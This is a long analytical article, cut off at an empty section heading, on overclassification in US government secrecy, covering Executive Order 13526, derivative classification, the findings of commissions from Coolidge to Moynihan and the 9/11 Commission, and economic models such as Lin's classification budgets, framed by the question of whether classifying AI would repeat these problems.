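# Overclassification as a weakness of government secrecy, and whether classifying AI would repeat it

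## How government classification works and what counts as too much

Overclassification means marking information as an official secret when it does not need that protection, or marking it too highly, too broadly or for too long. Governments classify information, restricting it to people they have vetted, to keep war plans, intelligence sources and similar matters from adversaries. Critics in the United States have argued for decades that unnecessary secrets make the necessary ones harder to keep. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter in the 1997 report of the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan federal inquiry, makes this argument throughout. The problem matters for artificial intelligence because a government that classified AI research and trained models wholesale would put them under the same system.

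### The order and its three levels

Presidents write nearly all of the American rules on secrecy, an arrangement Lauren Harper objects to in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026). They do it by executive order, a directive that binds the executive branch and that any later president can replace. President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) replaced an order that Bill Clinton signed in 1995 and George W. Bush amended in 2003, and it is still in force in December 2026. Michael D. Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification from within the National Archives. He cited the order as the source of the rules in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions*, published in August 2026. ISOO's list of notices, which runs into November, mentions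 no successor.

Under Obama's order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have original classification authority, a written authorisation from the president, the vice president or an agency head. The government must own, produce or control the information. The information must fall within one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Finally, the official must judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

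The expected damage also determines the level of classification. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials should leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about whether to classify it, and choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and it forbids classifying basic scientific research unless the research clearly relates to national security.

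On paper, then, the rules lean towards openness. But "damage" means harm to the national defence or foreign relations, and the order does not define where harm becomes serious or serious harm becomes grave. The Moynihan Commission thought that reasonable people could disagree about which level to use, and even about whether to classify at all. It found that classifiers mostly chose the middle level, with 71 percent of classified information marked Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret.

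### From one decision to many documents

Suppose engineers on a military programme measure the distance at which a new radar first detects a small aircraft. An authorised official decides that an enemy who knew the figure could plan attacks around it, judges the damage serious, and marks the figure Secret. This is original classification, the first decision to classify a piece of information. The official must also record their identity, a reason (citing one of the eight categories is enough) and a release date. If the official cannot determine an earlier date, the default is ten years, which can be extended to twenty-five if the information is sensitive enough to require it. Only a few kinds of information, such as the identity of a human source, can be classified for longer.

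The figure then goes into a classification guide, a written list of which facts about a programme are classified, at what level and until when. Staff can then use the figure without going back to the official who made the decision. A test engineer repeats it in a trial report, a contractor puts it in a maintenance manual, a budget officer puts it on a slide, and an analyst compares it with the range of a foreign radar. Each of them consults the guide, or copies the marking from an earlier document, and stamps the new one Secret. This is derivative classification, and Obama's executive order requires no special authority for it. Derivative classifiers must identify themselves, list their sources and carry the markings forward. If the analyst draws on one source due for release in ten years and another due in twenty-five, the new document is due for release in twenty-five.

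Nearly all classification is derivative, meaning that people carry over markings from an earlier decision or a classification guide. In 2017, the last year for which the Information Security Oversight Office published such figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. Their counting was poor, but no plausible error would close a gap that large. One overcautious line in a guide can therefore produce thousands of needless secrets even if everyone applies it correctly. The people applying it must respect the original decision. They can challenge it, and the executive order on classification tells agencies to encourage challenges and protect challengers from retribution, but challenging a marking takes more effort than copying it.

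Classification guides vary in quality. The Moynihan Commission counted thousands of them, many hundreds of pages long, and found that some contradicted one another while others ignored facts that were already public. For ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), inspectors reviewed nine guides line by line and found eight deficient. The guides came from the Departments of Commerce and State and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two did not give a classification level for each item, and three lacked specific reasons or left the decision to the user. Nine guides are a very small sample, and these are drafting faults, so they do not measure how many facts were wrongly classified. But when a guide gives no reason for an entry, its user cannot tell exactly what needs protecting, and a cautious user will classify too much.

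Inadequate training once contributed to overclassification. In the 1990s the Commission found that many people who classified derivatively did not know they were doing it. Obama's order now requires them to take training at least every two years, with an emphasis on avoiding overclassification, and suspends their authority to apply markings if they miss it.

### Who may see a secret

To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know. A clearance is an official finding, after investigation, that the person may be trusted with secrets up to a given level. Need-to-know means that someone in the executive branch has determined that the person requires that specific information for a lawful government task. Someone with a Top Secret clearance is therefore meant to see only those Top Secret files that their job requires.

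Obama told agencies to establish that a person needs access before starting the clearance process, and to keep the number of people with access in line with the mission. He also told them to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to everyone who qualifies. These instructions conflict, and shared networks have made the conflict worse because nobody decides whether each reader needs a particular document. The Moynihan Commission gave the example of Intelink, the intelligence agencies' internal version of the internet, on which growing numbers of cleared staff could open material that they had no real need to see.

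Agencies have responded by adding barriers. Some documents are marked as not to be shared without the originator's consent. The strongest barrier is the special access programme, which has a restricted access list and protection beyond the ordinary levels. Only a few of the most senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level will not protect it. The order limits each programme to a "reasonably small" number of people and requires a yearly review. The intelligence agencies have their own version, called compartments. The existence of some military programmes, known as "black" programmes, is itself secret.

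Two other kinds of protected information lie outside this scheme. One is Restricted Data, which is information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them, or the use of that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats it as classified from its origin, without any official deciding to classify it, so people call it "born classified". Obama's order leaves Restricted Data to that Act, so the order's presumption against classifying in cases of doubt does not apply.

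Controlled unclassified information is not secret in the legal sense, but laws, regulations or government-wide policies require agencies to protect it. Personal records are an example. Before there was a common programme for such information, the Moynihan Commission found at least 52 markings in use on unclassified material. Staff sometimes mistook them for a fourth level of classification, and some officials admitted to classifying information improperly because they did not trust other agencies to protect it otherwise. A separate order, Executive Order 13556, now governs the programme, and ISOO issued new guidance under it in September 2026. The category can also become a substitute for secrecy. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposal to let the defence secretary withhold such material from the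 public.

ISOO, which President Carter established in 1978, oversees both programmes. It issues binding directives to agencies on marking, safeguarding and training, inspects agencies, takes complaints and reports to the president every year. However, it carried out only five on-site inspections in the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies do most of the daily policing themselves and must review samples of their own markings.

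### What counts as too much

Needless classification, the plainest form of overclassification, occurs when nobody could describe any real damage that release would cause. The Moynihan Commission found that agencies protecting weapons systems had also classified information about logistics and administrative support for them, although disclosing it probably could not have done any harm. When the Commission's staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one answer was "I'm not sure", and another was that this was how the office prepared its materials.

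A marking can also be too broad, covering harmless material next to a real secret. One intelligence agency marked a memo about a "family day" for employees' relatives as Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover. Leaving out the name would have made the memo unclassified. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the Commission because a single word revealed a secret relationship. Obama's order is meant to prevent this by requiring classifiers to mark which portions of a document are secret and, whenever practicable, to move a small secret into a separate annex.

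Information that deserves protection can still be classified at too high a level or put in a compartment it does not need. This seems to have happened with satellite imagery. Starting in 1995, the government moved an estimated 95 percent of the imagery from one type of sensor out of a tightly held compartment and issued it at the Secret level. This let the armed forces use it, since few of their members were cleared any higher. The threat may have changed, or the old restriction may have been stricter than necessary, but either way the restriction had kept the imagery from soldiers.

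Information can also stay classified after the reason for secrecy has passed. The rule that a derivative document takes the longest classification term among its sources makes this more likely, and declassification is slow. The interagency panel that hears final declassification appeals had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, and ISOO traced more than half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines for responding.

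Judging any particular marking is harder than these examples suggest. Pieces of information that are harmless separately may properly be classified together if the combination reveals something new, so an outsider looking at a single page can be wrong about it. Legally, a document is overclassified if its marking breaks the order's rules. The Moynihan Commission wanted a stricter standard, under which officials would also weigh the cost of secrecy and the likelihood that anyone is trying to get the information. A document can pass the legal test and fail the Commission's, since officials can describe some conceivable damage from a great many disclosures. An audit that checks markings only against the order will miss such cases and so count fewer documents as overclassified.

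Overclassification has a cost to public accountability, because voters and legislators cannot judge conduct that they cannot see. That cost is real and has a large literature of its own, but the concern here is the cost to security, the very thing that classification exists to provide. Three separate claims make up the case that such a cost exists:

- The dilution claim is that protecting too much leaves less protection for each real secret.
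- The respect claim is that needless secrecy makes staff careless or contemptuous of the rules.
- The spread claim is that classifying more forces the government to clear more people, each of whom is a possible source of loss.

Each of these three claims can be true or false independently of the others, though people often run them together, as in Justice Potter Stewart's line, quoted by the Moynihan Commission, that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". An agency whose security budget grew in step with its secrets would avoid dilution, but its staff might still stop taking classification stamps seriously because they saw them on every document. An office where everyone follows the rules may still have too few guards and investigators for its files. Spread depends on who needs the documents. If cleared engineers stamp more of their own paperwork, the government doesn't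 need to clear anyone new, but if supply schedules are classified, it has to clear the supply clerks. A rise in the number of clearances would therefore be some evidence for the spread claim, provided that the extra secrets had caused it, but would not be evidence for or against the other two.

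## What commissions of inquiry concluded

The claims that overclassification weakens protection and respect for secrecy date back to at least 1956. In November of that year, a Defense Department committee chaired by Charles Coolidge reported that the classification system was "so overloaded that proper protection of information which should be protected has suffered". It also complained of a "casual attitude toward classified information, at least on the part of many". The Moynihan Commission quoted both passages in the first chapter of its 1997 report, citing the committee in a footnote.

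### A committee appointed to stop leaks

Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's defence secretary, appointed the Coolidge committee because he worried about leaks of military secrets. In his letter of instruction, he asked about regulations, procedures and ways of finding leakers, but did not mention overclassification. Coolidge, a former assistant secretary of defence, served with four retired senior officers. In three months they consulted about fifty people, including the heads of the military departments, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and members of the press.

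The Coolidge Committee (1956) concluded that the Defense Department both withheld and leaked too much information. It found staff classifying administrative papers that had nothing to do with national security, and trying to hide things that could not be hidden, such as the appearance of a new aircraft that had to leave a factory beside a public highway. It argued that the volume of such material impaired the classification system. It compared security rules to Prohibition, which failed because Americans will not obey rules that they do not accept as necessary and reasonable. An infantryman under fire understands why he should take cover, but an official can easily forget about enemy agents, who work quietly. If many of the documents he handles are classified for no good reason, he will find the extra effort of following the procedures unreasonable.

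Some of the committee's observations fit this argument badly. It judged that careless breaches of the physical rules, such as those on locking safes, were reasonably under control, though a casual attitude ought to show up there first. The leaks that troubled it seemed to come from high-ranking people who wanted to help their own branch of the armed forces in disputes over strategy and money, a motive they had whether or not other documents were needlessly classified. The committee also did not think that clearing the backlog of old secret files would do much to protect current ones, which counts against the simplest version of the dilution claim. It cited no secret that the government had lost because of overload.

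Still, these were military insiders who were not advocates of openness. They called the classification system "sound in concept" and wanted grand juries to question journalists about the most damaging leaks. They had been asked only about leaks, but they named overclassification as one of the system's two main faults. Given their other views, they are unlikely to have done so out of sympathy for the press.

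### From the Wright Commission to the Joint Security Commission

Congress had meanwhile set up its own inquiry under Loyd Wright, a former president of the American Bar Association. According to *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to the Moynihan Commission's 1997 report, the Wright Commission worked for eighteen months without holding a public hearing. In its June 1957 report, it warned that overclassification endangered national security, but for a different reason than the Coolidge Committee had given. It argued that needless secrecy slowed science and technology and so made the country lose its lead over its rivals. The Commission wanted to abolish the Confidential level and make it a crime for anyone, including journalists, to knowingly disclose classified information. Moynihan wrote in *Chairman's Foreword* that nobody seriously considered its proposals.

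Justice Stewart's remark about classifying everything dates from 1971, when the Supreme Court refused the Nixon administration's request to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In a concurring opinion, Stewart reasoned that because the executive has to guard its own secrets, it would be wise to keep few of them. Otherwise, he wrote, cynical and careless people would disregard the system, and others would manipulate it to protect or promote themselves. Reformers have quoted the line ever since, sometimes as if it were a finding. But the case was about whether courts could block publication, and Stewart offered the remark as common sense. It lends a justice's authority to the claim that overclassification erodes respect for the system, but it isn't evidence for that claim.

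Later panels disagreed about how serious the problem was. In 1970 a Pentagon science task force under Frederick Seitz called for "major surgery". In 1985 a commission under Richard Stilwell, a retired general, told the defence secretary that the policy was adequate but that the department was mostly failing to carry it out.

The Joint Security Commission, set up by the defence secretary and the director of central intelligence, reported in February 1994 after nine months of work. It found "unacceptable levels of inefficiency, inequity, and cost". It proposed a single level of classification with two degrees of physical protection. It also urged officials to practise "risk management", which meant spending money where a loss would hurt most instead of trying to prevent every conceivable loss. This advice applies the dilution claim to security budgets. The proposal was mainly about cost and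 simplicity, and the commission saw less classification only as a possible by-product.

Its main idea failed. According to the Moynihan Commission, even a more modest plan to eliminate the Confidential level was dropped during the drafting of President Clinton's 1995 order. The armed forces would have had to buy new safes to store all their Confidential papers to the Secret standard, and officials feared the change would undermine past and pending prosecutions under the Espionage Act. Clinton did create a board to make security policy, but it worked by consensus, so the least willing agencies could weaken any proposal they disliked. Nearly two years after Clinton asked the board for rules on the physical protection of secrets, it had not produced them.

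### The Moynihan Commission's access and methods

Title IX of the U.S. Congress' *Foreign Relations Authorization Act, Fiscal Years 1994 and 1995* created the Moynihan Commission and gave it two years to investigate classification and security clearances. The commission could issue subpoenas, and agencies had to help its members and staff obtain clearances. The president chose four of the twelve members, and the two party leaders in each chamber of Congress chose two each. The Moynihan Commission's *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* lists a politically mixed group, with Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, as chairman and Larry Combest, a Republican congressman from Texas, as his deputy. Other members included the conservative senator Jesse Helms, the political scientist Samuel Huntington and John Deutch, who ran the CIA for most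 of the inquiry.

The Moynihan Commission's *List of Commission Meetings and Programs* records ten formal meetings between January 1995 and December 1996, and round tables with defence contractors and with advocates of public access. Members visited the FBI and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and interviewed two convicted spies, Ronald Pelton and Michael Walker, in prison. Staff met people from nearly a hundred organisations, including Britain's Security Service and Coca-Cola, as well as more than two hundred other individuals. They sent a questionnaire about sensitive but unclassified information to 47 departments and agencies, and 44 replied.

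They also read classified documents inside the agencies. On one visit to the NSA, staff looked at about a hundred and found that nearly every intelligence report still carried a marking that Clinton's order had abolished more than a year earlier. NSA officials had put off changing their software because they expected the rules to change again. The "family day" memo and the meeting agenda that was secret because of one word also came from the Commission's own dealings with intelligence agencies. Reading files can reveal habits but not how common they are. The Commission did not try to settle how much material was classified needlessly, since existing estimates ranged from about one percent to 90 percent.

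The examples did support the Moynihan Commission's description of classification "by rote". The Commission found that officials often classified whatever fell into an eligible category, without separately asking whether disclosure would do damage. It partly blamed President Reagan's order, which for more than a decade had said that information meeting its tests "shall be classified". President Clinton's order changed "shall" to "may".

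### Secrecy as regulation, and leaks by loyal officials

Moynihan wanted the public to think of secrecy as a form of government regulation. He drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who had argued that bureaucracies routinely keep secrets. Because most regulation governs how citizens behave, the government publishes it, but it does not tell citizens what secrecy rules keep from them. Since the New Deal, Congress had given citizens ways to read and challenge regulations, but secrecy had no comparable check. On this view, overclassification is ordinary over-regulation by officials whom no outsider can correct. The Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* said that, apart from nuclear matters, secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret".

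Holding a secret also gives an agency power over other agencies. Moynihan's main example was VENONA, the army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage in America. The army began passing its results to the FBI in 1948, but nobody told the CIA about the project until 1952, and historians have found no definitive evidence that anyone told President Truman. The Soviet Union learned of it in 1948 from William Weisband, a cipher clerk spying for Moscow, about four years before the CIA did. The codebreaking deserved its secrecy, but the case shows that tight restrictions can keep a secret from colleagues even after an adversary has learned it.

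Officials may also undervalue information that is not secret. In 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free surveyed a thousand Cubans and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. American agencies received the survey, but the next year the government went ahead with the Bay of Pigs invasion, which depended on a popular uprising that never came. Moynihan suspected that the survey might have had more influence if it had been classified.

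In its strongest statement about disrespect for the rules, the Commission reported that it had become almost routine for "officials of unquestioned loyalty" to reveal classified information to win policy disputes or to support a policy already settled. It blamed the size of the system, arguing that leaks, often from senior people, increase as secrecy spreads, and that each leak further lowers respect for the rules. Some officials responded by writing less down. The deputy secretary of state told a Senate committee that the government had kept no written record of its decision not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia partly because written information is more likely to come out.

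This is good evidence that powerful people did not treat classification as binding, but weaker evidence that overclassification was the reason. An official who leaks to win an argument would have the same motive in a system with few secrets, and Moynihan complained that nobody suffered for leaking. The Commission described secrecy as resting on three pillars: classification, vetting people and punishing rule-breakers. When officials think one pillar is weak, they tend to compensate by extending the others. If so, unpunished leaks lead to more classification, and overclassification may be an effect of leaking as well as a cause.

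### Fewer secrets, better kept

The Commission's central conclusion was that "secrets can be protected more effectively if secrecy is reduced overall". Its argument was mostly about resources. The government must pay to store each classified item securely, control who receives it, investigate everyone who needs it for their work, and eventually review it for release. Spending this money on harmless papers leaves less for protecting dangerous ones.

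The Commission thought that security officials were spending money badly. Most of the money for vetting people went on the investigation before a clearance, which could include interviews with neighbours who barely knew the candidate. Yet few spies join the government intending to spy. Most start later, when they already hold a clearance, because of personal troubles or greed. This gives the spread claim some support, because each additional clearance adds a person who should be monitored for decades, and the government was putting relatively little effort into monitoring. The Commission did not estimate how many clearances overclassification had caused, or how many spies better monitoring would have caught.

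To cut the amount of secrecy, it proposed a statute. Presidents had issued six classification orders since 1951, usually when the White House changed parties, and officials who disliked an order could wait for the next one. Under the Commission's law:

- officials could classify information only if they could demonstrate a need, and would have to weigh the public benefit of disclosure;
- information would stay secret for no more than ten years unless the agency recertified it, and for no more than thirty unless release would demonstrably harm a person or a continuing government activity;
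- a national centre would coordinate declassification;
- nobody could use the law as authority to withhold information from Congress.

The Commission acknowledged that definitions alone would not stop people determined to classify something, but it hoped that a law would at least give officials grounds to refuse and supervisors grounds to ask why.

The members of Congress who had sat on the Commission turned the proposal into the Government Secrecy Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, they introduced it in both chambers with bipartisan support. A Senate committee approved a version in 1998, but Congress never passed it. Parts of the programme took effect without the Act. Obama's order created a National Declassification Center in the National Archives, and the order's identification and training rules for derivative classifiers match the Commission's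 recommendations.

### Symptoms and causes in computer security

Studies in the 1990s showed that hackers and foreign governments could easily get into federal computer systems, so some members of Congress suggested putting sensitive but unclassified data on those systems into new or existing classification levels. In its chapter *Information Age Insecurity*, the Commission objected that classification "addresses the symptoms rather than the causes". The data was in danger because the machines were vulnerable, sometimes for reasons as basic as poor passwords. Classifying a file changes who may lawfully read it but does not fix those weaknesses.

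The government was neglecting computer security, and classifying more files would not make up for that. It spent more than $25 billion on information technology in 1995, while the federal laboratory responsible for the security of its unclassified systems had 25 people and a budget of $4 million. Agencies often assigned computer security to a security officer as a third or fourth extra duty. The Commission reported that building protection into a system at the planning stage took 5 to 10 percent of a project's budget, while adding it after something had gone wrong took as much as 25 percent.

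Classifying data does provide some technical protection, because classified files have to be kept on separate, specially approved networks. The Commission would reply that extending this treatment to millions of documents would be very expensive. It considered better computer security cheaper, though it gave no figures for the comparison. It also doubted that detecting intruders could rule out unauthorised copying, even on classified systems. The Commission's argument about computer security depends less on staff attitudes than its other arguments do, because a weak system remains vulnerable even if staff take the rules seriously.

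### The 9/11 Commission and the Declassification Board

The attacks of September 2001 drew attention to a different problem, that of officials keeping information from their colleagues. Lee Hamilton, who had sat on the Moynihan Commission, was vice-chairman of the bipartisan 9/11 Commission, which reported in 2004. It found that security requirements encouraged overclassification and excessive compartmentation. Officials risked punishment if they shared too much, gained little by sharing, and faced no consequences for the long-term harm of classifying too much. The commission also judged that publicity about the August 2001 arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member, might have derailed the plot. But legal barriers and poor management explain much of the failure to share information before the attacks, so the case is weak evidence about classification itself.

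The 9/11 Commission recommended sharing more information to "restore a better balance between security and shared knowledge". This fits awkwardly with the claim that a secret is less safe when more people can see it, since opening databases to more analysts increases that number. Reducing the number of secrets removes the conflict only for material that the government could safely release. For everything else, officials still have to weigh the chance that another analyst might connect two facts against the risk that another employee might sell them.

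Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board in December 2000 to advise the president, who appoints five of its nine members. Congressional leaders appoint the rest. In 2012 the Board told Obama that existing practices were outmoded and unsustainable and kept too much from the public. It recommended reducing the three classification levels to two and creating a "safe harbor" for officials who decide in good faith not to classify something. The safe harbor addresses a complaint that dates back to the Coolidge report, that superiors often blame staff for releasing too much and rarely for protecting too much. The Board's 2020 plan focused on digital records, which had become too numerous for people to review page by page. It again recommended two levels, and it also called for a new way to measure how much agencies classify and what it costs.

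### How much weight the inquiries can bear

The people behind these findings were well placed to judge. They came from both parties and could see classified files, and many had run the agencies they criticised. Some reached conclusions that went against their own side's interest. One official account of the CIA's habits carries more weight because a serving CIA director helped write it.

The commissions did not reach their conclusions independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Moynihan Commission opened its case by quoting the Coolidge Committee, and Congress had already adopted the conclusion in the law that created the Commission, which declares that if the government classified a smaller amount of truly sensitive information, "the information could be held more securely". Some recommendations also recurred. The Wright Commission wanted to abolish the Confidential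 level in 1957, the drafters of Clinton's order tried to in 1995, and the Declassification Board was still asking for two levels in 2020. So did complaints about the need-to-know rule. The Wright Commission noted disagreement over how well it worked, ISOO found "widespread indifference" to it in 1984, and the Joint Security Commission called its enforcement inadequate ten years later. This repetition is good evidence that the problems lasted, but it does little to establish what they caused.

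None of the inquiries tested whether reducing secrecy led to fewer losses. The Moynihan Commission reported that classification decisions had fallen to their lowest number since counting began in 1979, and that the intelligence agencies had cut their compartments from an estimated 800 to about 300 in under a decade. It could have asked whether the agencies that cut most then lost fewer secrets, but it treated the reductions as progress in themselves. The comparison would have been difficult because, as the Coolidge Committee had pointed out in 1956, investigators can count only the disclosures they learn of, and the others are probably the most damaging, since they are likely to include successful espionage.

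## Models of why too much is classified and how that could weaken protection

The inquiries gave reasons for their conclusions but did not explain, step by step, how needless classification leads to lost secrets. Simple models can do this, and they make it easier to see what evidence would count against each claim. The numbers in such models are mostly guesses because little has been measured. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) reported that the government had invested almost nothing in research on how reliably officials classify.

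### The classifier's choice

Suppose an official who releases something harmful faces a penalty of 100 units, in the form of blame, a damaged career or prosecution. The effort of marking a document is equivalent to 0.1 units. If q is the chance that release would do harm, leaving the document unmarked carries an expected penalty of 100q, so the official does better to mark it whenever q is above 0.1 percent. Given a thousand documents that each have a 0.2 percent chance of harm, this official would classify all of them to prevent about two harmful releases.

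A needless marking also burdens other people, who have to store the document, investigate those who need to see it, or do without it if they are not cleared. If the total burden on the country is 5 units, classification is worthwhile for the country only when the chance of harm is above 5 percent. Even a diligent, honest official will still classify documents whose chance of harm is between 0.1 and 5 percent, because most of the burden falls on others.

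Several observers describe similarly lopsided incentives. J. William Leonard, a former director of ISOO, wrote in *When secrecy gets out of hand* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) that the government routinely punished unauthorised disclosure, but that he knew of no official punished for classifying something improperly. In 2011, Elizabeth Goitein and David Shapiro of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, listed fear of repercussions and time pressure among the causes of overclassification. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 paper, adds that government agencies lack the commercial reasons that push companies to disclose how their systems work, and already have a classification system for hiding that information.

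The chance of harm is also hard to know. Aftergood (2013) pointed out that the justification for secrecy is often uncertain or probabilistic. The executive order sets no minimum probability of harm. An official who keeps a harmless document secret never finds out that it was harmless, whereas a damaging release may be in the newspapers the next day. Even an official who began with an accurate sense of the risk therefore learns to be more cautious.

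If this model is right, classification should rise when penalties for disclosure rise, and most of the increase should be in borderline material. A rough test came in 1947, when Stalin unexpectedly raised the penalties for officials who carelessly disclosed secrets. In *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017), the economic historian Mark Harrison treats the change as a natural experiment and reports that state employees shifted effort away from the government's goals. That supports the idea that officials respond to lopsided penalties, but Soviet punishments were so severe that the case cannot show how strongly an American official would respond.

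The 1990s are harder to explain with this model. After Clinton's 1995 order, agencies declassified about 400 million pages in two years, and the Energy Department released about 70 categories of nuclear information. Steven Aftergood noted in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, his 1999 review of a book by Moynihan in Issues in Science and Technology, that the executive branch had started most of this itself, with some pressure from outside groups, while Congress opposed much of it. Officials who faced only the incentives described above would not have done so. Presidents and department heads probably have other incentives, such as a reputation for openness, so the model fits the person marking a document better than the person setting policy.

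### Secrecy as power

Max Weber argued that officials' advantage over outsiders comes from what they know, and that every bureaucracy tries to increase that advantage by "keeping secret its knowledge and intentions". The model can include this as a benefit b that the official or the agency gains from each secret. The official then marks a document whenever 100q + b is more than 0.1. If b alone exceeds 0.1, the official marks it even when there is no chance of harm.

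Fear and power therefore lead to different patterns of overclassification. An official who acts from fear leaves plainly harmless papers unclassified, while one who wants power classifies them too, especially those that a rival agency, a congressional committee or a journalist could use. An audit could check whether needless markings cluster in doubtful cases or in papers that matter to a dispute. Some of the Moynihan Commission's examples fit neither pattern, since nobody gains much influence from a secret briefing slide. They suggest that officials often find it easier to stamp a paper than to think about whether it should be secret, in which case markings would follow office habit and vary little with content.

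Rulers can also use secrecy to control their own subordinates. Harrison's *Why Secrets?* (2004) used a formal model of Stalin's economy and found that leaders gained from keeping economic information secret when their agents were tempted to trade privately, when the agents trusted one another little, and when secrecy took few resources. The last condition implies a testable prediction that any government should keep fewer secrets if secrecy takes more resources.

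### Lin's classification budgets

Herbert Lin, a computer security specialist, proposed making secrecy more expensive for the people who create it. Economists expect people to overuse a free good, meaning something that costs its user nothing. Lin applied this idea to classification in *A Proposal to Reduce Government Overclassification of Information Related to National Security* (2014). Each paragraph of a classified document is already marked with its level, so software can count the words at each level, multiply each count by a price for that level and add up the results. In Lin's example, a Secret word costs 5 points and a Top Secret word costs 50, so a document with 450 Secret words and 200 Top Secret words would score 2,250 + 10,000 = 12,250.

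Lin converted points into dollars by dividing the $11.6 billion the government spent on the classification system in 2013 by that year's 80.2 million classification decisions. This gave about $145 per decision, or $3.60 a word if each decision covers a forty-word paragraph. He set Top Secret at ten times that price. Each office would receive a budget reserved for producing classified documents, and could use some or all of any money left over for other purposes the following year. An office that overspent would have to move money from elsewhere or earn credit by declassifying old documents. Lin would give less credit for documents that were about to be released anyway.

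Lin expected people to try to game the system. Cramming many secrets into one long paragraph would not help, because the charge is by the word. Writers who mentioned fewer secrets to reduce the charge would be doing what he wants. A reviewer objected that analysts might leave out details that their cleared colleagues needed. Lin conceded that this could sometimes happen, but thought that short memos were often more useful and unclassified writing could reach far more people. The Center for Effective Government's *Could Secrecy Caps Reduce Over-Classification?* relays another objection, that nobody should put a price on national security.

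Lin acknowledged a more basic weakness in the proposal, which is that the software cannot distinguish a justified marking from an unjustified one. In the model of the classifier's choice, a budget raises the cost of marking from 0.1 units to nearer 5, which moves the official's threshold towards the country's. But it raises that cost equally for a family-day memo and for the identity of an agent, so an office short of money might leave a real secret unmarked. Lin therefore wanted audits and better classification guides alongside the budgets. He suggested starting with a few offices, or just showing writers their scores. A trial with real money would test the free-good explanation, because an office that kept classifying as many words as before would have some other reason for doing so. *Reducing Government Overclassification of National Security Information* (Lin, 2023) made the case again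 after classified papers were found in the homes of Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Mike Pence.

### A fixed guarding budget

The simplest version of the dilution claim assumes that an agency splits a fixed budget B equally among N documents, so each gets B/N. With $1 million and 1,000 documents, it spends $1,000 on each. If it adds 9,000 needless secrets, it spends $100 on each, and the original 1,000 lose nine-tenths of their protection.

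This depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agency cannot tell the important documents from the others, or that the rules prevent it from treating them differently. An agency that puts its most valuable secrets in a special access programme can keep spending $1,000 on each of those, even if it spends less on the rest. The second is that each extra document costs about as much to guard as the last. This was roughly true of paper, which needs safes, couriers and inventories. On a shared secure network, most of the cost is for protecting the network itself. If that costs $900,000 a year and each file adds $1, guarding 1,000 files costs $901,000 and guarding 10,000 costs $910,000, only about one percent more.

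The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made the same distinction when it commented on the government's rising security costs. It noted that some costs are fixed regardless of how much agencies classify, while overclassification probably adds to the marginal costs. Lin's $145 averages fixed and marginal costs together, so it is a poor guide to what an agency would save by creating one fewer secret.

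Handling rules can make each additional secret document cost much more than its storage. The Soviet Union required its offices to record every movement of a secret document, and those records were also secret, so staff had to track them too. Harrison called this a "secrecy multiplier". In the KGB archive of Soviet Lithuania, at least a third of the papers from 1954 to 1982 were such records, or at least 50 for every 100 papers of real business. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013) compared the burden to a turnover tax on government. This one regional archive may not be typical, and Harrison put the comparable American burden in 2010 at roughly a tenth as much. But it shows that needless secrets can take up a great deal of staff time even when storage is cheap.

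Excess secrecy therefore more plausibly dilutes attention. Security officers can investigate only so many alerts, and reviewers can read only so many pages. Readers may also become less careful. Suppose that following the handling rules takes a reader 1 unit of effort, and that the reader puts the harm from mishandling a real secret at 5 units. Following the rules then seems worthwhile only if at least a fifth of the documents with that stamp are real secrets. Below that share, a reader who relies on this calculation will stop following the rules, even for the real secrets. This puts the respect claim into numbers, and it resembles the legal scholar Hathaway's (2021) argument that classification can breed sloppiness. The argument fails if people follow the rules for fear of punishment, whatever they think of the stamp. The experiments and surveys on how staff behave bear on whether they do.

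Overclassification could even help the defender by hiding real secrets among harmless papers. A thief who grabs 100 papers at random from a cabinet holding only 1,000 real secrets gets 100 secrets, but gets only about ten if the cabinet also holds 9,000 harmless papers. This protection disappears once the thief can search the files or copy all of them, as is often possible on a network.

The budget model would be hard to defend if agencies with more secrets per dollar of security spending did not lose more secrets, after adjusting for how attractive those secrets were. For networks, the attention model predicts that losses will rise with the number of alerts per investigator and the share of markings that are needless, and will depend little on the number of files.

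Excess secrecy could also weaken protection by hiding flaws from people who might fix them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026), a game-theoretic study, found that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting wide scrutiny. This finding applies to the design of defences such as software, but not to a spy's identity, because outside scrutiny would not make the spy safer.

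### More holders, more chances of loss

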